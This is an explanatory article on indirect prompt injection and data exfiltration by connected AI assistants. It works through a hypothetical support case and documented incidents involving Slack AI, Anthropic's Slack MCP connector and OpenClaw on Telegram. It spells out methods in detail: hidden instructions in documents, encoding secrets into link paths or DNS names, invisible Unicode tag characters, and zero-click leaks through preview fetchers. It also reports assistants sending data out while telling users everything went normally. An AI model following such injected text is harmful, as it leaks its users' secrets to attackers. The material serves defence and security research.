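# How AI assistants leak data through link previews and outgoing messages

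## How a connected assistant can leak what it reads

An AI assistant is a product, built on a language model, that reads a user's data and can act through other services. It might search a mailbox, open files on a shared drive or post to a team's chat. Developers usually call it an agent when it takes several steps by itself to finish a task. A connector links the assistant to one outside service. Many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), describes a host (the application the user works in), clients that run inside the host, and servers that the clients connect to.

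Connectors let an assistant draw on several services for one request, which is most of their appeal. They also mean that the same model reads a stranger's text and a company's private data during the same task, while it is able to send information out. An attacker who controls the stranger's text can try to exploit this for exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a party not entitled to it. The assistant sends the data itself, using permissions its user gave it, so the attacker does not need to steal a password or break in.

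### An example

Suppose Dana works in customer support at a software company, and a customer sends her a document describing a fault. She asks her assistant to read it, check in the engineers' private channel whether the access code for the repair server is still current, and post a summary to her team's chat. The summary doesn't need to include the code. But the customer, or someone else who could edit the file before it reached Dana, has added a paragraph in tiny, pale type asking any AI system that handles the file to pass the code along.

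The task then runs like this:

1. The assistant opens the document, and the hidden paragraph enters its working context, the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. If the product also loads links or images it finds in the file, a request can already leave for an outside server. The code is not in the context yet, so that request could carry only what is, such as Dana's name or her earlier conversation.
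2. The assistant searches the private channel and finds the code. Its search words go to whoever runs the connector, which is a small leak of its own if that is an outside company. From now on the code and the hidden paragraph sit in the same context.
3. The assistant posts the summary to the team chat. If the post contains a link with the code in its address, the chat platform may fetch that link to build a preview, and the code leaves with the request.
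4. The assistant may send another message, say an acknowledgement to an address given in the document. The code can leave in the text of that message.
5. A colleague opens the summary. If it includes an image stored on an outside server, the colleague's application requests the image, and the image's address can carry the code.
6. The assistant tells Dana that it has posted the summary.

### Why the model follows the hidden paragraph

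The paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text in material the assistant reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Specialists call this form indirect because the attacker never types anything into Dana's assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. It traces the attack to a mismatch of authority, in which the outside content steers the agent although its author has no right to direct it.

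Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains the mechanism in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the document as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of words, so it cannot reliably rank instructions by their source.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a cure. Programmers can write a query so that the database engine never treats the user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary between commands and input, because it only predicts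 the next token from the text so far. David C suspects that prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

Injected text does not have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, with a short list of tasks, and states that the assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a checking service. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

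Success rates vary widely with the model and the set-up. He and Zharmagambetov (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic has since claimed that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer models in a test it commissioned in July 2026. The models were running in Claude Code, its programming product, in a mode that automatically screens risky actions. Willison (2026) would like to believe this result but wants independent confirmation. He also doubts that any such mode could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary set-up instructions lead the agent to run a malicious software package.

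### The confused deputy problem

When someone gets a program to use legitimate authority that it has and they lack, the program is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system permitted the write, and the billing information was lost.

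In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the company and the user, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

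Dana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It can read the private channel and post to the team chat because Dana can. Whoever wrote the hidden paragraph can do neither, and only needs to get the assistant to do both. In *Silent Egress* (egress is any network request or message that leaves a system), Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) note one difference from the older cases, where it was unclear whom the deputy served. An agent serves one user, but it is unclear what that user intended because the request and the injected text arrive together.

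David C sees a deeper difference. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. He likes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would bar Dana's assistant from the private channel as soon as it opened the customer's file, which would protect the code but make the task impossible.

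### Three conditions, and which one to remove

Willison called the combination that makes this theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An assistant with only two of these is not open to this particular attack, though it may have other problems.

Security engineers describe the same thing with the terms source and sink. A source is a place where untrusted text or private data enters the assistant's working context. A sink is a place where the assistant's output can carry data to someone outside. The theft needs both kinds of source, here the customer's document for the untrusted text and the private channel for the private data. The post to the team chat is the sink. Usage varies slightly. OpenAI's guidance on resisting prompt injection uses "source" to mean the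 attacker's way of influencing the system, while its help page on *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data, also applies the word to apps that hold such data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's observation into a design rule. An agent should have no more than two of the three properties within one session, and an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. In Dana's case, if the assistant may read only text from trusted authors, it cannot open the customer's document, which was the point of the task. If it instead has no access to private data, it can write the summary but cannot check the code. If the limit is on what it sends, so that it may post only plain text to the team's own channel or must show Dana the draft before it sends anything else, it can still do everything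 she asked, though she gives up some links and a little time.

Willison calls the path by which data leaves the system "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the system much less useful. Vendors seem to agree. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, and says the makers fixed most of them by closing that path.

Another reason, a technical one, is that ordinary code can still check an outgoing request after the model has followed the attacker's instruction. Lan and colleagues compared defences on a small open model, with 30 runs for each. When they added a firm warning never to obey web content to the model's instructions, data still got out in two-thirds of the runs. When they blocked every destination that wasn't on an approved list, the model tried to send the data in all 30 runs, but none of it arrived. They had chosen an attacker's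 domain that was plainly not on the list, so this result is a best case for the defence.

Lockdown Mode restricts web browsing to cached pages, may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in its replies, and turns off its agent mode and long research tasks. OpenAI warns that data may still escape through apps that remain enabled, and that an injected instruction can still make an answer wrong. Blocking outgoing data also doesn't prevent damage inside the system, such as deleted files. Meta accounts for this by defining its third property as the ability to change state or communicate externally, which is broader than Willison's definition.

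Someone also has to know every way data can leave. MCP users can freely add connectors from different makers, and Willison thinks there are almost limitless ways for a tool to pass data outward. Any tool that can make a web request can do it.

### Three routes out

Two of the three routes in Dana's example work because a program that requests a web address sends that address to the server, and servers commonly log the addresses they receive, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If the assistant has appended the access code to a link that points to the attacker's server, a single request for that link lets the attacker read the code in the log, even if the page is empty.

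The first route is a link that software fetches automatically. Chat systems such as Slack and Discord fetch links in messages to show a title and a preview image, which is called unfurling. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how a chatbot with access to private data could post a link whose preview request leaks that data. In Dana's case, the code would leak moments after the summary appeared, even if no colleague clicked the link.

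A message to an outsider can carry private data in its text, without any such trick with addresses. Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that sorts a user's inbox. A spam message contains an instruction to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker, and the bot complies using its ordinary email-sending function. Dana's assistant would do the same if it put the code into the acknowledgement at step 4. The recipient might also be a service, such as a public issue tracker, where anybody can read what the assistant writes.

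A message can leak data even when everyone who receives it is entitled to read it, because displaying it can trigger a request to an outside server, usually for an image. In May 2026, Willison recorded a case in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and images in those emails could send data out when the user opened them. A rule that restricts recipients would not prevent this, because the recipient is the victim. The request may also come hours after the assistant has finished, from a colleague's phone, so the assistant's own logs will not show it.

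### Why a harmless-looking reply proves little

Dana reads that the assistant has posted her summary. That is true, but it would also be true if the code had leaked by any of the three routes. Reading the summary may not reveal a leak either, because a link's label can hide its real address and an image can be too small to see.

Lan and colleagues measured how often this happens in a test system. Their agent had sensitive data in its context and a tool for making web requests, and the user asked it only to summarise a page. The injected instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text, which the system loaded automatically. (The preview delivers the attack here, rather than leaking the data as it does in Dana's chat.) In 423 of 480 runs, a request reached the researchers' collection server, and in 95% of the successful attacks the reply to the user looked benign. No request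 reached the server in 120 runs with ordinary pages. The set-up favoured the attacker because it used one small model with a minimal system prompt and put the secret in plain view. The 88% success rate is therefore weak evidence about commercial products, but a reply can look benign while data leaks, whatever that rate is. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, attackers had to conceal the attack as part of their task, and all 13 models, which were much stronger than the one Lan and colleagues tested, proved vulnerable.

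*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined 4,979 recorded runs of systems in which several agents share a job, using older models such as GPT-4o. In 41.7% of the runs, the agents' messages to one another or their shared memory contained data that the task did not require, while the final output did not. This is exposure inside the system rather than a leak to an outsider, but an auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed every case.

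An incriminating transcript does not prove that data leaked, either. In the runs where Lan and colleagues enforced an approved list, the agent attempted the theft every time, but nothing got out. To find out what happened to Dana's code, an investigator needs the record of outgoing requests and messages, including those that the chat platform and her colleagues' devices sent.

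## How a link preview is made and what its request reveals

In Dana's example, the access code can leak because the chat platform fetches the assistant's link to build a preview, a small card with a title, description and image. The program that makes the request, called the preview fetcher, can run on the sender's device, the recipient's device or the platform's server.

The feature is much older than AI assistants. Telegram, for example, introduced it for most websites in 2015.

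### From an address to a card

Platforms differ in the details, but a preview generally involves these steps:

1. The application detects an address in a message. Slack previews only a full address, one that begins with http or https, according to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, a guide for developers.
2. The fetcher looks up the host name, the part of the address that names the server, in the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS is the internet's directory, and it returns the numerical IP address at which the fetcher can reach that server.
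3. The fetcher requests the page. The request includes the rest of the address and normally a user agent, a line of text that identifies the program. Slack uses the name Slackbot-LinkExpanding and Discord uses Discordbot. Telegram's fetcher appears as TelegramBot in Cloudflare's *Telegram Bot*, an entry in a directory of automated visitors.
4. The server may reply with a redirect, which points to a different address. Microsoft's fetcher follows redirects, according to DataDome's *(Bing) MicrosoftPreview*, a page from a company that sells bot detection. A developer on Wikimedia Phabricator, the issue tracker for Wikipedia's software, found that Telegram's fetcher does not, at least for Wikipedia pages.
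5. The fetcher reads metadata that the site's owner has written for previews. Open Graph tags in the page's code give a title, a description and the address of an image, and Twitter Card tags do much the same. A site that supports oEmbed offers a ready-made description of the content at a separate address, which the fetcher then requests.
6. If the metadata points to an image, the fetcher requests that as well. Slack's also fetches any video or audio file that the tags refer to, to check that it is valid.
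7. The platform stores the result so that it doesn't have to repeat the work each time somebody shares the link.
8. The application draws the card.

Data in the address leaves at step 3, or at step 2 if it is part of the host name. The later steps affect only what comes back. Slack's fetcher requests as little of each page as it can, but even a request for a few lines contains the whole address.

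A message without a card may therefore still have caused a request. According to Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences*, a card might not appear if the page has no preview data, the message contains more than five links, or someone posted the same link in the conversation within the past hour. The fetcher has to request the page to find out whether it has preview data. Slack doesn't explain whether it skips the request in the other two cases, but its developer guide states that its servers "must fetch every URL in a message" to determine what kind of content each one leads to. Users can also turn previews off in their own preferences, which Slack presents as a choice about what they see.

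Stored results offer little protection either. Slack keeps them for around 30 minutes across its whole service, and Snap does the same for Snapchat, so a second person who posts the same link within that time may not trigger a new request. But a link that contains a newly stolen secret is a new address, so it has no stored result. MarcP (2024), a user of the support forum for the Discourse discussion software, was trying to correct a preview in Telegram when he found that adding an arbitrary value to the end of his link made Telegram fetch the page's metadata again.

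### Which parts of an address carry data

Suppose the attacker owns the domain reports.example and Dana's access code is r7-4419. The assistant could put the code in any of four places:

| Part of the address | With the code in it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | r7-4419.reports.example | Whoever runs the DNS servers involved in the lookup, then the web server |
| Path | /faults/r7-4419 | The web server |
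| Query | ?ref=r7-4419 | The web server |
| Fragment | #r7-4419 | No outside server, because web requests leave it out |

The URL's path and query are the obvious places to put leaked data. Encryption hides both from the networks that the request crosses, but not from the attacker's server, which receives the request and decrypts it.

The DNS lookup alone reveals the host name. To find the IP address for r7-4419.reports.example, a DNS server must query the name server responsible for reports.example, which the attacker can run. DNS servers often have stored answers for popular names, but nobody has looked up this one before, so the query reaches that name server. The code leaks even if a firewall then blocks the page request or the page doesn't exist.

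A host name has less room for data than the rest of the address. It can have at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots, and DNS ignores capitalization. An encoding with 32 symbols carries 5 bits per character, so roughly 145 bytes would fit in front of the attacker's domain, which is plenty for an access code or a few passwords.

The path and query can hold much more. Capital letters, small letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore make 64 characters that can appear in an address without being encoded. Each can represent 6 bits, because 64 is 2 to the power of 6. An address with 2,000 such characters holds 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, which is enough for 46 encryption keys of 32 bytes or 93 passwords of 16 characters.

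This calculation applies to any kind of data, including binary files. Ordinary letters and digits can go into an address unchanged, taking up one character each, though many punctuation marks take up three. An address of 2,000 characters could therefore hold about a page of English prose. The model can leak a short code without encoding it.

The figure of 2,000 is a cautious convention rather than a technical limit. The current standard for web requests recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 characters, which would hold 6,000 bytes, though individual fetchers may accept more or less. An attacker can also leak more than one address can hold by spreading the data over several.

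### Where the fetcher runs

In *Link Previews* (2020), the best-known comparison of fetchers, Mysk and Bakry tested popular chat applications on iPhones and Android phones and sorted them by who opens the link. Threema, TikTok and WeChat made no previews, which the researchers considered the safest choice.

In iMessage, Viber, WhatsApp and Signal (if the user had turned previews on), the application on the sender's device downloaded the page, built the card and attached it to the message. The recipient's application could then show the card without opening the link. The website's operator could see the time of the request and the sender's IP address, which indicates an approximate location. Mysk and Bakry thought this acceptable because they assumed that people trust the links they send.

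The researchers found two applications in which the recipient's device opened the link as soon as the message came into view. This arrangement is the worst for privacy because anyone could send a link to their own server and learn the recipient's IP address and roughly when the recipient saw the message, even if the recipient never tapped the link. In a group chat, each member's device would presumably make its own request. The researchers did not name either application because one developer was still working on a fix.

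Most of the others, including Slack, Discord, Facebook Messenger, LinkedIn and Zoom, used a server. The website then receives the platform's IP address and user agent, but no information about the people in the conversation unless the link's URL contains it. Discord also delivers preview images from its own servers so that the site hosting an image doesn't receive viewers' IP addresses. Slack does something similar, partly to hide details of the page a viewer came from, which can include the name of a team or project.

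A server-side fetcher gives the platform a copy of whatever the link leads to, which may be a contract or medical record that the sender shared through a private link. Mysk found that Discord's servers would download up to 15 MB of a file and Slack's up to 50 MB. Instagram's servers had no limit, and after the researchers sent a link to a 2.6 GB file, Facebook's servers downloaded about 24.7 GB in total because several servers fetched it at once. Instagram's and LinkedIn's servers also ran code from the linked page, which let the page make further requests from inside the platform.

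Server-side fetching also conflicts with end-to-end encryption, which is meant to let only the sender and recipient read a message. LINE, an encrypted messenger, sent links to its server anyway, and the server passed both parties' IP addresses to the linked website until LINE changed this behavior.

A link preview can expose the recipient even when a server makes it. Microsoft's servers make the previews for Teams and copy each thumbnail image to a Microsoft domain so that recipients don't contact the original site. Positive Security's *MS Teams* (2021) describes how a sender could alter a message to point the thumbnail to another server. Teams on Android then loaded the image directly from that server, exposing the recipient's IP address and user agent. Positive Security reported the flaw in March 2021. When it checked again that December, the flaw appeared to be gone.

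In a leak like Dana's, the fetcher's location determines whose IP address the attacker sees, but the website receives the full path and query wherever the fetcher is. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (2024), the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this by posting a link to his own website through a Slack app. His server's log then showed the full address next to the name Slackbot-LinkExpanding.

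Dana's attacker would see a similar entry containing the code. It wouldn't name Dana or her company, but the attacker knows where the document went and could use a different link for each target to tell them apart. The user agent would also reveal which chat platform the company uses.

Slack's server makes the preview request, so the request never crosses the company's network, and a firewall there can't record or block it. If the sender's or recipient's device fetched the preview instead, the request would at least start from a machine that the company might monitor.

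### What the main platforms do

Mysk and Bakry's results are six years old, and they name neither Teams nor Telegram. The platforms' own documentation fills some of the gaps.

Slack says that it previews all links in messages from users and apps by default. But in an example from the same guide, a link to a text page posted by an app gets no preview unless the app asks for one. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both concern whether a preview card appears. If Slack's servers fetch every address to find out what it leads to, they make the request with or without a card. Rehberger's test, which used a plain message with no preview settings, also suggests this. An app can stop the request by switching off previews for both text and media when it posts.

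Microsoft's *Link unfurling* describes Teams previews for any link. The administrator's switch for previews was on by default in April 2024, according to Microsoft's *Teams settings and policies reference*. The switch still appeared in May 2026 in *Manage messaging policies in Teams*, which gives no default. In the free version of Teams, the preview service requests the page while the user is still typing. If the page has no usable data, the service uses Bing instead, and Microsoft warns that it may send Bing any address a user enters. The documentation mostly covers links that people type or paste, so it is less clear what happens when a bot posts one.

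Telegram's *Link Previews* (2015) explains that its software also starts analysing a link before the message is sent, once the user pastes it, and that the user can remove the preview first. The requests come from Telegram's own IP addresses, which is why the developer on Wikimedia Phabricator concluded that its servers make the previews by default. Telegram evidently stores the results for some time, since Wix's *Updating Your Page's Link Preview in Telegram* tells website owners to use a Telegram bot when an old preview persists.

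| Platform | Who fetches | By default? | How long it keeps the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Slack's servers (Slack) | Yes for users' links; its guide is inconsistent on text links from apps (Slack) | About 30 minutes (Slack) |
| Microsoft Teams | Microsoft's servers, as of 2021 (Positive Security) | Yes, as of April 2024 (Microsoft) | 30 minutes for previews that an app supplies (Microsoft); not established for others |
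| Discord | Discord's servers (Discord) | Apparently yes, whenever someone shares a link (Discord) | "For a while" for images and video (Discord); no figure established |
| Telegram | Telegram's servers (Wikimedia Phabricator) | Yes; the sender can remove the preview (Telegram) | Not established |
| WhatsApp | The sender's device in 2020 (Mysk); current behaviour not established | Not established | Not established |
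| Signal | The sender's device in 2020, with previews turned on (Mysk); current behaviour not established | Not established | Not established |
| iMessage | The sender's device in 2020 (Mysk); current behaviour not established | Not established | Not established |

The last column means something slightly different for the last three platforms. When the sender's device makes the card, it sends the card with the message, so recipients' devices have no reason to fetch the page again.

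### Why the design made sense when people chose the links

When a person shares a link, they have usually copied it from a browser, so the address existed before the conversation and contains nothing from it. When the preview fetcher requests the page, the website's operator learns little more than that someone shared it. A person who wanted to leak an access code could send it directly to an outsider, so the preview fetcher gives them no new ability.

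In the privacy debate of the time, Mysk and Bakry worried about exposed IP addresses, copies of private files, enormous downloads and code running on the platform's servers. These are serious problems, but they all arise from what a link leads to or whom it identifies. The researchers had little reason to consider an address that someone had built from the conversation's private contents, and they did not consider one.

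Slack's policy on robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner wants automated programs to avoid, rests on a similar assumption. Slack used to obey these files but stopped after users complained that too much of the web was out of reach. It argues that its fetcher is not a crawler, because it doesn't follow links from page to page and because "we're acting on behalf of a human". That description is fair when Dana pastes a link to a news article, but poor when her assistant posts a link it built by following instructions in a stranger's hidden paragraph. Slack's server can't distinguish the two cases, because both links arrive in a message from an account with permission to post.

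A model can write a new web address using anything in its working context. It can do this in a moment for an attacker who has no access to the data, without anyone at the company reading the link first. The attacker once needed someone to click the link, but PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click. The result is a zero-click leak, in which data gets out without the victim clicking a link.

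Mysk and Bakry could accept sender-side previews because the sender presumably trusts the link. That assumption is also weaker when the sender is an assistant that has followed an injected instruction, because its posting the link is no evidence that the link is safe. Whether the preview request happens at all then depends on the software the assistant uses to send messages, since a program that connects to WhatsApp or Signal might not build previews as the phone app does.

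People took a while to notice the problem. In *21st August 2024*, a note on Rehberger's post, Willison (2024) described it as a vulnerability he "hadn't thought about before", almost two years after he had named prompt injection. Slack now advises developers to consider disabling previews when their app posts messages from a language model.

Many products rely on an approval step, where the user must confirm an action before the assistant carries it out, but a preview that starts before the message is sent can leak data before the user confirms. Suppose Dana's assistant places its draft in the message box and waits for her to press send. If the application treats the draft like text she pasted herself, it may request the link while she is still reading. The code would then be in the attacker's log even if she deleted the draft.

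## Previews of links that the assistant writes

A preview request can leak private data only if the data is in the link, so an attacker has to get the assistant to put it there. In August 2024, PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, showed an assistant writing a user's secret into a link, though the user still had to click it. That month, Johann Rehberger explained how a chat platform's previews could leak the data without a click.

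### Slack AI and the click

Slack AI lets people ask questions about their workspace, an organisation's own area of Slack. In 2024 it searched the private channels the user could read and all the public channels, including those the user had never joined. An attacker's message and a user's secret could therefore end up in the model's context together.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* gives an example involving an API key, a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. A developer keeps the key in a private channel with no other members. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts an instruction there. The instruction tells the model to answer any request for the key with a fake error message and a link for logging in again, with the key in the link's query.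 The attacker doesn't know the key, so the instruction contains a placeholder for the model to replace with the key.

When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search finds both the developer's note and the attacker's message. Slack AI displays the error and the link. If the developer clicks, the key goes to the attacker's server.

Willison (2024) called the attack "a little hard to follow" in *20th August 2024*, perhaps because the attacker never uses the assistant or sees its answer. The victim triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question.

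The developer would have had few signs of the attack. The link's label hid its address unless the developer hovered over it. Slack AI cited only the developer's own private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In another demonstration, which delivered a phishing link instead of stealing a key, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

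The attack required an account in the workspace and a click. PromptArmor thought an attacker might soon no longer need the account, because Slack AI began to use uploaded files and connected drives in its answers on 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported the problem. It thought an outsider could then hide an instruction in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so it had not tried this. When SC Media, a security news site, asked Slack's owner Salesforce about it, the company's representative did not answer.

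Slack initially rejected the report. On 19 August it told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in the first video came from a public channel, which any member of the workspace can search. Slack called this "intended behavior". Its reply did not address PromptArmor's concern that text in a public channel could control what the assistant did with the contents of a private one.

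PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In its statement, Slack (2024) described a way to "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances", and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what the patch changed.

### How previews remove the click

Willison linked to Rehberger's post on 21 August, the day after PromptArmor published. Rehberger considered a chatbot that reads a website for its user. The site contains instructions to write a link ending with something from earlier in the conversation. If the chatbot follows them, Slack requests the link as soon as the chatbot posts it. The chatbot can leak data this way just by replying, without a tool for sending email or making web requests.

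Slack's default covered several ways for an app to post, including one for messages that only one person in a channel can see. So even a reply that no colleague can read may cause a request to an outside server. Rehberger added that an attacker could hide the stolen data in the link with invisible characters, so a user who looked at the link would see nothing odd.

Rehberger had tested only part of this attack. The entry in his server's log came from a fixed link that he had posted himself, and he included the injected instruction only as an illustration. He had shown that Slack would request a link posted by an app, and PromptArmor had shown that a model would write a secret into a link, but neither had yet shown a complete zero-click leak in Slack.

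### The full chain and who could break it

In Dana's example, the complete attack has six steps, and different people are in a position to stop each of the first five.

| Step | In Dana's case | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text arrives | The assistant opens the customer's document | Dana's company, by limiting which outside documents the assistant may read |
| The assistant reads private data | It finds the access code in the engineers' channel | The administrator who decides which channels it can search |
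| The model builds an address | It adds the code to a link to the attacker's server | The model's developer, by training it to ignore such instructions, though this is unreliable |
| The assistant posts a message | The summary appears in the team chat with the link in it | The assistant's developer, by checking outgoing links, or Dana, if she has to approve the post |
| The platform fetches the link | Slack's server requests the full address | The connector's developer, by telling Slack not to make a preview, or Slack itself |
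| The attacker's server logs the request | The attacker reads the code in the log | Nobody; the company can only replace the code |

Blocking either of the first two steps would prevent the assistant from doing its job, since Dana asked it to read the document and check the channel. Training the model helps, but no model resisted every attack in the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe.

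Dana's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because she would be deciding whether the summary is fit for her colleagues to read. To catch the leak, she would have to inspect the address behind the link's label and know that Slack contacts that address when the message is posted. Deleting the message a minute later wouldn't help, because Slack would probably have contacted the address already.

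Stopping the fetch is the least disruptive fix, since the summary still appears and the link still works, just without a card beneath it. However, the connector's developer, who can most easily make this change, isn't harmed if the code leaks, and Dana's company may not even know who that developer is. The link also still contains the code, so if a colleague clicks it, the code leaks in the way PromptArmor demonstrated with Slack AI.

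### Anthropic's Slack connector

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published reference servers, which are example connectors for developers to use or adapt. The Slack connector could read channels and post messages, and it left Slack's link previews on for the messages it posted. *Security Advisory*, a 2025 post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates the complete attack with this connector.

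One demonstration closely resembles Dana's case. A user asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, to analyse a document and post a summary to their team. The document contained an instruction to find the latest message in one Slack channel, add it to a link and post that link in a private channel. Claude did so, and Slack's preview fetcher sent the message to Rehberger's server as part of the link's address.

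In the other demonstration, a developer used Claude Code to examine a source code file. The file contained an instruction in Unicode tag characters, which are invisible on screen but readable by the model. Claude Code opened the project's .env file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and posted a link containing an API key from it. Rehberger had previously reported that Anthropic's models follow instructions written in these characters. Anthropic does not consider that a security vulnerability.

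Rehberger reported the connector's flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the connector on 29 May. He couldn't tell whether the two events were related. Anthropic retired many of its other reference servers around the same time, so it may have been planning to archive this one anyway. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the archive's notice, which rules out further security updates or bug fixes. Anthropic told Rehberger it didn't object to his publishing the flaw, and he published it without a patch from the company.

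He expected Anthropic not to request a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of security flaws. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign these identifiers, supplied one instead. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published the entry, *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), on 2 July. It describes the flaw as zero-click exfiltration through Slack's preview bots, and assessors have rated its severity from high to critical.

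The connector had more than 14,000 downloads a week when Rehberger wrote his advisory, and he estimated there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. Downloads are only a rough guide, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day, while a copy on a laptop can run for months without another download. An installation is also at risk only if its assistant reads both private data and text from strangers. Still, the number of downloads shows that many people were using software that nobody would fix.

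Archiving the code didn't disable copies already in use. *Slack MCP Server*, a 2026 guide from Morph, a company that sells tools for programming agents, describes the archived connector as "still functional".

### Why one private channel did not confine the data

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger warned against assuming that an assistant could safely post without approval if an administrator configured Anthropic's connector to post to only one private channel. This assumption rests on the idea that the worst outcome would be a strange message that only a few colleagues could see. He thought many users were gradually letting assistants use their tools unsupervised, which he called the "normalization of deviance".

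The permission controls where the message appears, but not what Slack does with it afterwards. When the assistant posts, Slack confirms that the connector may write to the channel. Slack's fetcher, the second confused deputy after the assistant, then sends a request to the server named in the link. The fetcher uses Slack's own internet connection, so the connector's permissions don't apply to it. The attacker doesn't even need a Slack account.

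Restricting where the assistant posts also doesn't restrict what it reads. The API key in the Claude Code demonstration came from a file on the developer's computer and had never been in Slack. Data from any other connector in the same session, or the user's earlier conversation with the assistant, could leak the same way.

### Why one link caused several requests

One link can also leak the same secret several times. When Rehberger used a link to an image, his server received requests from three Slack programs: Slack-LinkExpanding, Slackbot and Slack-ImgProxy. He didn't explain what each does. Slack checks what a link leads to before it fetches an image for the card, which could account for two of the requests. Slack-ImgProxy presumably delivers the image to viewers.

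Each of the three programs requests the full address, so each request contains the secret. The attacker gains little from the repetition, since one request is enough, but someone investigating the leak could mistake three log entries for three separate thefts. A defence aimed at only one of the programs would not stop the other two from sending the secret.

### What has replaced the connector

The Model Context Protocol's list of reference servers describes the Slack connector as "Now maintained by Zencoder", a company that makes programming assistants. According to Glama's *slack-mcp-server*, Zencoder's version contains code from Anthropic's original with substantial changes. Morph lists the changes as a newer MCP toolkit, stricter input validation, better error handling and support for connections over HTTP. Morph doesn't list any change to previews, so it is unconfirmed whether Zencoder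 fixed the leak. A company that switched to this version because it is maintained would still have to test it for the leak.

A popular independent connector from a developer called korotovsky restricts posting more tightly. Its documentation, *Slack MCP Server*, explains that posting is off by default and that an administrator can enable it for particular channels only. While posting is off, an assistant can't use the connector to leak data through a preview. Enabling posting for only one private channel would not by itself prevent such leaks, for the same reason as with Anthropic's connector.

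Another community connector leaves previews on unless the assistant turns them off. Glama's *post_message*, which documents the connector's posting tool, lists the preview settings among the values that the model supplies each time it posts. This is a poor place for a security setting, because an attacker who can get the model to write a link can probably also get it to leave previews on, and doesn't need to when they are on by default.

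Slack now runs its own MCP server, which Claude, Cursor and Perplexity can use. With the user's permission, it can search private channels and direct messages, and it can send messages to any type of conversation. Administrators approve the apps that connect to it and can review its activity in an audit log. Slack advises users to think carefully before connecting other MCP servers at the same time. Another server could supply either the injected text or the private data.

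As of October 2026, Slack's overview of its server doesn't mention link previews. For limits on how often an app may send messages, it refers developers to the documentation for Slack's ordinary posting method. The reference page for that method lists previews as on by default. If the server posts in the ordinary way and nobody has changed the default, its links will get previews too, but Slack hasn't confirmed this. Rehberger recommends using connectors from the product's own maker, which is more likely to keep fixing them. That is a good reason to prefer Slack's server to an abandoned one, but it doesn't show whether links sent through Slack's server get previews.

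### OpenClaw and Telegram

In February 2026, PromptArmor described the same leak in OpenClaw, an agent that people use through messaging apps such as Telegram. If a user asks OpenClaw to read a web page that contains a hidden instruction, the instruction can make OpenClaw reply with a link to the attacker's server that has the user's private data in the query. Telegram requests the link to make a preview, so the data leaks as soon as the reply arrives. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was vulnerable with its default Telegram settings.

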